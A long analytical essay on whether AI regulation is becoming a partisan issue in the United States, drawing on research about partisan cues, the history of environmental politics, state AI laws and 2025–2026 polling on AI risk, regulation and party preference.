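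Trump's two retreats show that a president can give way to criticism from the other party, but not that public opinion was the cause. Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after share and bond prices fell, so investors were pushing in the same direction as voters. On AI, investors and voters would probably push in opposite directions. The post itself says that getting Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market would be "exceedingly difficult".

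Biden's border policy shows only that a president needn't do the opposite of what his opponents demand. The reaction to Sanders is the most relevant example, because it concerns how people respond when a politician they dislike takes up a cause they support. But the people who replied chose to, and they probably disliked the cameras already. We can't infer from their replies how people with no opinion would react, and those people are the most likely to follow a party cue. A party may also find it easier to change opinions about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced, than opinions about higher prices or immigration agents on the streets, which many voters have experienced themselves.

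If Guardrails Alliance succeeded in making the Democrats the party that stands up to AI money, AI regulation would go from having support in both parties to being mainly a Democratic cause. None of the examples covers a cause that went through this change.

The post's practical advice depends less on these examples. It argues that Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a pause, and that he will support one only if voters come to care much more about the issue. Because many of the largest audiences are partisan, it recommends that advocates seek them out on both sides and fund right-wing groups that worry about AI. It argues that few groups are likely to refuse money because the donor also supports their opponents, except perhaps when the donor is as famously partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

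Separate organisations might avoid the trouble that Humans First had when people brought anti-Trump signs to its protests, but Republicans would still notice whom the left-wing groups attacked. Four of Guardrails Alliance's five general-election targets were Republicans, and the fifth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The more industry-backed Democrats it opposes, the more easily Republican voters will believe that its quarrel is with the companies.

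## How political issues become partisan

Republicans may react to whom Guardrails Alliance attacks, but they may also turn against AI regulation regardless of what the group does. Advocates lose little by siding with one party if party leaders divide over an issue whenever it suits them. But if leaders are partly responding to advocates' alliances, a campaign with allies in only one party could turn the other party against it. Research on public opinion shows fairly clearly that leaders can change their supporters' views. Advocates' influence on leaders is harder to measure, and the best-documented case is American environmentalism.

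### How a split develops

Few voters can judge a climate model or a plan for testing AI systems, so many rely on cues from their party. According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), they may follow these cues and their preferred media mechanically, with little concern for accuracy.

A partisan split begins when prominent politicians take a side, perhaps because an interest group asked them to or because their opponents took the other side. Reporters then cover the subject as a contest between the parties, so people who follow the news learn where their party stands. Many supporters adopt that position, and some of the other party's supporters move away from it. Activists and donors then punish leaders who abandon the position, for example by backing a primary challenger, which leaves leaders much less free to compromise.

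Suppose 70% of each party's supporters back a policy, and half of them, whatever their current view, will adopt the view their leaders express. If both parties' leaders endorse the policy, support rises to 85% in each party. If one party's leaders endorse it and the other's oppose it, support rises to 85% in the first party and halves to 35% in the second. A national poll would still show a comfortable majority for the policy, because overall support would fall only from 70% to 60% while the gap between the parties grew from zero to 50 points.

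Some disagreements depend less on political leaders than others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. Superintelligence is probably more like climate change, because few people grew up with beliefs about it. Religious objections to merging people with machines may be harder for politicians to shift.

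### Experiments on party loyalty

Researchers find it hard to separate loyalty from conviction because most Republicans and most of their leaders are conservative. Donald Trump made this easier by taking both sides of several issues. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used his contradictory statements to test whether people would follow him whichever side he took.

BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes a survey that randomly assigned a representative sample of 1,300 Americans to three groups. The control group answered policy questions that did not mention Trump. The second group first read that he supported the liberal position, such as a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third first read that he supported the conservative one. The questions covered abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage.

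Many people moved towards a position after reading that Trump held it, whether it was liberal or conservative. The effect was strongest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. Some of these conservatives became more liberal on a policy because a Republican president endorsed it. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty influences opinion more than principle does. If a single sentence can move people on abortion or guns, which Americans have argued about for decades, it could probably move them on superintelligence too. But respondents heard from only one leader, whereas in a real campaign they would also hear other people reply.

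An experiment that Politico published in November 2025 measured such loyalty. The polling firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name) questioned 2,051 American adults online. Seb Wride, one of its pollsters, said that once a politician has announced a policy, it can be impossible to tell support for the policy from support for the politician. The firm therefore asked respondents to compare pairs of imaginary bills that listed only their effects on taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and who supported or opposed them (Newsmax, 2025). The pollsters could then calculate how large a tax rise would cancel out an endorsement.

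The typical Trump voter would accept $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 for one that Republican lawmakers backed without him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). In the same poll, people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would accept $61 for a bill backed by Democrats, but would support one backed by Trump only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. They would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or a 40-cent cut in the price of eggs, to avoid supporting a bill he endorsed.

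Newsmax presented the results as proof that Republicans would pay almost twice as much as Democrats for their beliefs. It compared the $65 with the $33, but the $33 measures dislike of Trump. It should have compared the $65 with the $61, which is nearly the same. Raw Story's *Trump voters reach ‘breaking point’ as prices continue to soar* drew the opposite lesson from the same $65, treating it as a sign that Trump's supporters were running out of patience.

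These prices probably exaggerate blind loyalty. The imaginary bills had no content, so a sensible voter would use the endorsement as the only clue to what else they might do. People also accept a hypothetical tax more readily than a real one. The comparison between endorsers is more reliable, because it applies the same method to each. It suggests that Republican members of Congress would give a coalition only limited protection if Trump opposed it. His support would help far more among Republicans, but it could drive away some Democrats.

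### How environmentalism divided Americans

Environmental protection was once popular in both parties. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, helped enact several major laws around 1970 and created the Environmental Protection Agency. Jeffrey Heninger says in AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* that this bipartisan support lasted through the 1980s, even though Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation. Reagan's administration helped design the international panel that reviews climate science. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations framework treaty on climate change without recording individual votes, because nobody doubted the result.

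The alliances that later divided the parties were already forming. Al Gore, a Democratic congressman who had studied under one of the first scientists to research global warming, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups found that climate change could unite campaigns for forests, clean air and energy conservation. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said they should "try to ride the global warming issue", since saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong. Some AI safety advocates now hope to use the issue of data centres in a similar way, and opponents could quote these advocates to argue that they don't mean what they say. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won endorsements from groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party contests.

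Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and contributions to politicians. Conservative think tanks accepted money from the fossil fuel industry and published work that cast doubt on climate science. A major think tank first published such work in 1991, but most of these organisations took no public position for several more years. Heninger thinks environmentalists might have persuaded some of them during that time.

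Two policies made the division worse. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, although those also produce little carbon dioxide. The administration offered exemptions to some industries to win support, which encouraged others to ask for their own. It abandoned the broad tax, and members of Congress who had backed it suffered in the 1994 midterms, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years.

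In 1997 the Senate unanimously rejected any climate treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. Gore then flew to Japan to save the Kyoto Protocol, which restricted only developed countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Between surveys taken before and after the public debate over the treaty, overall support for action stayed the same, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

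Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, published by AI Impacts, cites Gallup polls that show the gap between the American parties on the environment growing from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, the American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest, and seven of the economies had no significant gap. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but hardly divide over the environment. The level of hostility between a country's parties therefore doesn't determine which issues they fight about.

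Some campaigners hope a partisan fight will at least win their cause more attention and support. In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Heninger finds little sign that this happened. In 1990, more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, Democratic support stayed about the same while Republican support fell sharply. The Senate had unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it ratified none of the four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents could still act alone, but their successors could undo what they did. Barack Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it and Joe Biden rejoined it.

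Congress also passed fewer major environmental laws after 1990. Fewer new laws are needed once the basic ones exist, so Heninger counted major amendments as well. That solves part of the problem, but his count cannot show how many laws Congress would have passed if the parties had been divided on other issues but not on the environment. He nevertheless advises other movements to avoid becoming as partisan as environmentalism, in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (Heninger, 2024). Partisanship would also be an obstacle to a treaty limiting AI, because ratification takes two-thirds of the votes in the Senate.

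### Whether the movement caused the split

Republican voters might have turned against climate policy because Republican leaders told them to, or because Democratic leaders supported it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested these and other explanations. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly for 2001–2014 and annual for 1986–2014, and compared it with measures of news content, including statements by each party's leaders.

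Statements by Democratic leaders predicted scepticism more consistently than anything else the researchers measured, ZME Science (2020) reports. The statements came before the change in opinion. But voters could have been reacting to costly laws, if Democrats spoke up most when proposing them. To test the effect directly, the researchers showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. According to Big Think, the results supported the conclusion that leaders' signals increase scepticism among some people.

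An essay from the Breakthrough Institute makes the same argument about climate denial, disputing the usual account that blames conservative media. It argues that most of what Republicans heard about the danger came from politicians whose values they rejected. This is evidence against garrison's view that an unpopular messenger doesn't harm a popular cause, at least on a technical subject that people know mainly from the news.

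Politicians such as Gore are not the movement, however, and advocates cannot stop a politician from adopting their cause. Heninger assigns the advocates more of the blame. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the introduction to his series, he argues that climate scientists and environmentalists pursued alliances with Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* found very little support for this in Heninger's full report. It objects that he dismisses other explanations and treats the remaining one as proven, without saying what the movement should have done or what would have happened next. It adds that he seems to assume environmentalists could have produced a Republican Al Gore.

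The reviewer suggests another explanation, that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had interests no alliance could reconcile. In this account, both were powerful enough to win over a major party, and they clashed in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. The international evidence fits this explanation better than Heninger allows. Of the seven places without a significant gap in Pew's survey (Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), only Britain has had a large oil industry of its own.

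A clash of interests explains why fossil fuel companies fought climate policy, but not why they sided with one party. Heninger notes that they had not strongly favoured Republicans before, although Republicans were friendlier to business and more oil lies in states they win. The environmental groups' endorsement of Clinton and Gore may have made it easier for the companies to choose Republicans. It seems most likely that industry would have opposed serious climate policy whatever the movement did, and that the movement's alliance with Democrats helped determine which party took industry's side, and perhaps how soon. If so, AI safety advocates can expect some politicians to defend the AI companies, but they may be able to delay a whole party doing so.

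The campaign to save the ozone layer shows that regulating an industry need not divide the parties. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited them, a "monumental achievement" and credited negotiations between business and environmentalists. The Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988. Chemical companies could sell replacements, whereas oil companies would have had to enter a different industry. An AI company subject to a ban on superintelligence would be somewhere between the two, because it could keep selling its existing systems but would lose the product that many of its investors are paying for.

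### State AI laws from 2019 to 2022

American legislators began to regulate AI before the parties had settled positions on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this period to find out what sets off a party split. They identify four "partisan triggers":

- Problem definition: what legislators think is wrong, such as secrecy or racial bias.
- Policy tools: what a law would do about it, from requiring a notice to imposing a ban.
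- Stakeholders: who takes part in the debate, such as companies, academics or civil rights groups.
- Placement in a policy subsystem: which established field the issue joins. A subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and habits of thought that govern a field such as insurance or policing.

The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states completed the survey. Support for action on AI crossed party lines. Sixty-five percent of respondents preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

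Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about methods. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Support for increasing the government's AI expertise and capacity was also about 31 points lower among Republicans. Police use of AI worried 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, and autonomous weapons worried 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans. Similar shares of both parties, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans, expected self-driving cars to bring more risk than benefit.

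Only about 2% of those invited took part, and the sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap near the middle of the scale must be about 18 points for researchers to be reasonably confident that it isn't chance. The survey is good evidence of the large disagreements about policing and weapons, but weaker evidence that the parties agreed elsewhere, because it could easily have missed a ten-point gap.

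The researchers also examined four cases in which states had passed AI regulation, using votes, testimony and speeches. One of them, on hiring in Illinois, covered an original law and a later amendment:

| Measure | Main requirement | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: tools that assess defendants before trial | Public access to documents about the tools | Bail insurers, in favour | Unanimous |
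| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | No witnesses in the House committee | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Reports on applicants' race | Critics worried about small businesses | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Companies test themselves for discrimination and report | Insurers against, civil rights and consumer groups for | Party line |
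| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Six academics for, two industry witnesses against | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, stressed that nobody could see how the tools weighed each factor. He dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. Its most energetic supporter was a trade group for companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Republicans who usually listen to industry could support regulation because one industry wanted protection from another industry's product.

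Colorado offers the most useful comparison because it passed two laws a year apart, one on insurance and one on facial recognition. The insurance law was mild, with no enforcement, yet the parties split completely. The facial recognition law was stricter, and some of the insurance law's vocal opponents voted for it, so strictness alone cannot explain the difference. The insurance debate centred on racial discrimination and set civil rights groups against an experienced industry. In the facial recognition debate, discrimination was one concern among several, academics were the largest group of witnesses, and the companies that made the tools had few allies. That law also limited government purchases, which may be easier for Republicans to accept than limits on private business.

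Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately choosing a favourable policy field in which to debate an issue. Colorado's legislators combined policing with education, so the debate didn't follow the usual party lines on crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described how an algorithm had caused problems in the state's health programme for poor people. That turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about government use of technology.

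The researchers warn that some of this agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a weak law as a first step, while Republicans accepted it as a way to avoid a stronger one. The agreement would end when somebody proposed the stronger law. The study covers only laws that passed, so it leaves out bills that failed because the parties split. It also ends in 2022, before most voters had used a chatbot and before developers had organised their lobbying in the states.

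### The triggers and the four positions

Yudkowsky and Soares's single demand has an advantage in how it defines the problem. Legislators agreed more easily about a new problem that technology had created than about an old one it made worse, and losing control of a superintelligence would certainly be new. Populists talk about jobs and corporate power, on which the parties have long disagreed, though their campaigns on privacy and children carry less risk. Leicht's separate organisations would face the same disputes, but a fight over one group's law need not spread to the others. Advocates who work with developers can concentrate on technical faults that the parties have not fought over.

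Idaho also shows that such an advantage can require concessions. The bill won every vote after its supporters stopped asking for proof that the tools were unbiased. AI ethics advocates would have little reason to join a coalition that dropped the issue of discrimination to keep Republicans comfortable.

Advocates who work with developers want voluntary commitments and outside evaluation, which are the mildest tools. Leicht's plan also starts mildly, with disclosure rules like those both parties accepted in Illinois, but its later steps would test whether that agreement was real. A ban on superintelligence would need strong enforcement and probably more of the government expertise that Republican legislators were reluctant to fund. The Colorado pause shows that some Republicans will vote for a temporary halt, but it doesn't show that they would impose one on private companies. Populists' data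 centre moratoriums have a similar appeal, but taxes that redistribute AI profits would probably revive an old argument between the parties.

The choice of stakeholders is more awkward for populists. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as stakeholders to consult, by a full standard deviation. A campaign that sets unions and civil rights groups against technology companies would look much like Colorado's insurance debate. Populists could improve their chances by recruiting businesses that AI threatens, like Idaho's bail insurers. Leicht's proposed groups for artists and workers could do this too. The survey also gives some support to his reliance on experts, since legislators in both parties were equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical and security implications. Advocates who work with developers can bring along companies that Republicans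 respect, but then the companies will help write the rules. A single-demand coalition can invite witnesses from every camp, provided they don't argue about their other causes in front of the committee.

The policy field in which advocates place AI may matter most while neither party owns the issue. In December 2025, 18% of Americans preferred the Democrats on AI and 20% the Republicans, according to YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025). Leicht's narrow organisations could each choose a field where the parties still cooperate, such as child protection. Populists work in several fields at once, including labour and energy, and would be drawn into the party disputes in each. Advocates who cooperate with developers would keep AI in the field of technical standards and audits, where few voters would notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to treat superintelligence like nuclear weapons, which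 would place it in arms control, where some treaties have won votes from both parties. They would have to keep it separate from autonomous weapons, which sharply divided the legislators.

Opponents of a pause can also shift the debate to an issue that favors them. When Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, he moved the subject from safety to national rivalry. On that subject, a Republican who supports a pause has to explain why it wouldn't help China.

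## How far AI had become a partisan issue by late 2026

Mike Johnson's warning was about China, a subject on which American voters divide by party. In 2026 they divided much less over whether AI is risky and whether it needs more rules, but their opinions of the AI companies had begun to split by party. How partisan AI looks therefore depends on whether a pollster measures worry about AI, support for rules, trust in the companies, or willingness to fall behind China.

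### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

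Republicans and Democrats had reached the same level of concern about AI from opposite directions. Republican concern had fallen from 59% in 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and had kept rising. These changes largely offset each other in the national figure, which *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

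Polls from 2026 differ on whether Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans. In an NBC News poll from early March, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 56% of Democrats had a negative view of AI and 20% a positive one, while Republicans were evenly split, with 33% holding each view. But in July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

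These results can all be true. Someone who thinks AI is somewhat risky counts in the Wisconsin figures but not in YouGov's. If 85% of each party see some risk, but many more Democrats see a grave one, pollsters will find either agreement or a wide gap depending on how serious a risk they ask about. YouGov's interviews also took place after Trump had started attacking people who warn about AI, so Republican worry may have fallen since July, but we can't tell because the polls asked different questions.

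A coalition against AI progress should care most about opinions on speed. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The 64% are a large potential audience, though they don't necessarily want a law to slow AI.

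### Support for rules

Most people in both parties want more regulation of AI. In a survey that ended on 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. When researchers at the University of Southern California asked 2,980 people a similar question in October, 76% said "too little", including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans, and 72% of independents and others (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

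That 18-point gap may exaggerate the disagreement about rules, because the question also asks people to judge the current government. Democrats who dislike Trump have an extra reason to say his government is doing too little. The gap was narrower when pollsters asked what people wanted. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in a Fox News poll in May said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But the wording probably encouraged agreement, because few people want to sound opposed to the public interest.

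Majorities in both parties also supported a more specific proposal. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. But respondents didn't have to decide who would carry out the review or whether the reviewer could block a model, so this may be another pseudo-consensus like those in the state legislatures.

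The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal pre-emption, surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. In the national part of the survey, 62% said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*).

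Toscano and Stone also showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with a passage in which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said AI was working against "the working man". Only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. In a campaign, voters would know who was speaking, and some Democrats might like Hawley's argument less because he is a Republican.

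### Trust in the companies

Party differences over AI companies have grown since 2024. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known American brands. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

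In 2024, Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The national total was 59% both times, so it didn't reflect the new 12-point gap between the parties.

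AI populists can still find Republicans who distrust the companies, since more than half of Republicans had little confidence in them even after this change. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans, including most Republicans, didn't trust big technology companies "at all" to serve society's interests when developing data centres. Republicans may also stop warming to AI. They were the most trusting political group in a survey by Gallup (2026), but the share giving trusting answers had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

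### Willingness to fall behind China

In September 2026, 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). That is the main reason they might oppose a pause, and a poll that asked only about the danger would have missed it.

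Different wording can make this division disappear. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Forty-eight percent of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said limited regulation was riskier. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the result doesn't suggest that Republicans will reject any rule once someone mentions China. They may object more to slowing AI down than to regulating it, or opinions may have changed between March and September.

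Party differences were clearer when Fox News's May poll asked whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Voters split almost evenly, with 51% preferring coordination and 49% preferring to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose independence. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have more trouble persuading Republicans to support a treaty than persuading them that AI is dangerous. Still, people who want their country to write its own rules may accept a particular treaty, especially if a president they trust negotiates it.

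### Which party voters prefer on AI

Two September polls seemed to contradict each other about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll, released on 15 September, in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage".

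The first result is effectively a tie, because with 1,000 respondents, chance alone could move the gap between the parties by more than five points in either direction. Rasmussen also interviewed likely voters later, on 16, 17 and 20 September, after the Times/Siena interviews had ended and after Trump had raged online against AI "doomers". Some voters may have turned against Republicans between the two polls.

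The wording of the question and the available answers matter too. Fox News (2026) got nearly everyone to pick a party in April. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, many people said there was no difference or gave no opinion. In YouGov's poll from December 2025, most people preferred neither party:

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or no answer |
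|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Party loyalty can't explain the Times/Siena result on AI, since the same voters preferred Democrats on every other issue in the poll, even though people with no opinion about a party's AI policy will probably choose their usual party if a pollster presses them. Chance probably doesn't explain the 15-point difference between the Times/Siena and Quinnipiac results either, since it would rarely produce more than about eight points if each pollster interviewed about 1,000 people. Opinion may have moved quickly that month, or the questions may have brought different things to mind. Someone asked who would "handle" AI could think of protecting the public from it or of staying ahead of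 China.

Voters can also prefer a party on AI without wanting what it proposes. Voters under 30 favoured Democrats on AI by 32 points in the Times/Siena poll, but in Fox News's May poll they were less likely than voters aged 65 and over to call AI regulation urgent (69% compared with 84%). Young voters may favour Democrats on AI simply because they like Democrats more in general.

### What the parties' leaders did

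Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws. It also directed the head of the White House science office and Trump's AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress to pass. Sanders and Schneier argue that Trump sacrificed his populist credentials to serve the industry, and that opposition to data centres could eventually divide his supporters.

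His later signals were less consistent. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order with a request that AI developers could decline. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

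An order signed the same day as the accord also created a problem for anyone campaigning against superintelligence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, it told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general. Voters who adopt this usage could take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI, so pollsters who ask about such a ban will have to define the word.

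In Congress, Democrats lead the push for strong rules. Transformer reported in December 2026 on three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Sponsorship |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat |
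| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That goes further than the "formal review process" most Republican voters supported in June, but it is closer to what they supported than their president's voluntary approach is. Republicans in Congress have had their own plans. Toscano and Stone note that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed a large bill, and that Representative Jay Obernolte of California reportedly discussed a national framework with the White House. A list of sponsors also doesn't show how other members would vote if party leaders allowed a floor vote.

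### Did voters follow their leaders?

Pew asked the same questions before and after Trump returned to office in January 2025. These are the shares of each party who gave the more worried or distrustful answer:

| Pew's question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | June 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | February 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |
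| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | February 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |

On all three questions, Republicans became less negative and Democrats became more negative. The reversal on government is the easiest to explain, because people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Trump's order on state laws can't have started that reversal, because in March 2025, nine months before the order, Pew found with a differently worded question that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The parties' levels of concern had also converged before the order.

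Confidence in companies may have changed partly in response to the order, because Pew took its second measurement two months afterwards. But a presidential election, many new AI products and widely publicised predictions of job losses also came between the two surveys. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. It adds that young people lean left, so their fears about entry-level jobs would raise Democratic distrust even if no politician had mentioned AI.

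Anthropic is an exception. Its reputation hardly differed between the parties in May, although it had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters may have ignored the dispute, or it may have erased a partisan gap like the one for OpenAI, which Republicans rated much more highly than Democrats did. Comparing Anthropic's Axios Harris scores by party from before and after the dispute would help show which explanation is right.

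There is less evidence that Republicans followed Trump on regulation. The share of likely voters who told Rasmussen that the government needed to regulate AI rose from 61% in March to 64% in September. In October, most Republicans still said the government was doing too little. That month, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarised a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new government regulations. The USC survey, the latest with figures for each party, came before the election, so it can't show whether November's results or Trump's later remarks changed anyone's mind.

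Many Republicans may not have known which position to follow. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the "hoax" remark. It found that 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, although all of them had an opinion of his performance as president. Forty-two percent thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and the rest weren't sure.

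In the same poll, Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about Trump's handling of AI than about AI safety. Forty percent of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his AI policy, but 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats wanted to put safety first. A campaign could keep more support from both parties by asking people to back a safety measure than by asking them to condemn Trump's record.

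### Why these polls cannot prove the cause

A repeated cross-section surveys a new sample of the public each time instead of following the same individuals. It can show that a gap between the parties grew, but not that supporters changed their minds. Suppose each party has 100 supporters, and 60 in each distrust AI companies. Ten distrustful Republicans then become Democrats, perhaps over immigration, and ten trusting Democrats become Republicans. Now 50% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats distrust the companies, a gap of 20 points, although nobody has changed their opinion of AI.

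Pew could check for this because it regularly surveys members of a standing panel. Researchers could take the members who answered the questions about AI companies in both 2024 and 2026 and stayed with the same party, then compare their answers between the two years. If those who stayed Republican had become more trusting, changes of party could not be the whole explanation. The researchers would still have to separate Trump's influence from everything else that happened in those two years.

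A pollster could use Trump's changing statements about AI to repeat Barber and Pope's experiment. One randomly chosen group would read that he called fears of extinction a hoax, another that he doesn't mind guardrails, and a third nothing about him. All three would then say whether they supported the same law. Comparing their answers would show how much his statements affect support, and whether a favourable one would gain more support among Republicans than it lost among Democrats.

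### Left and right in other countries

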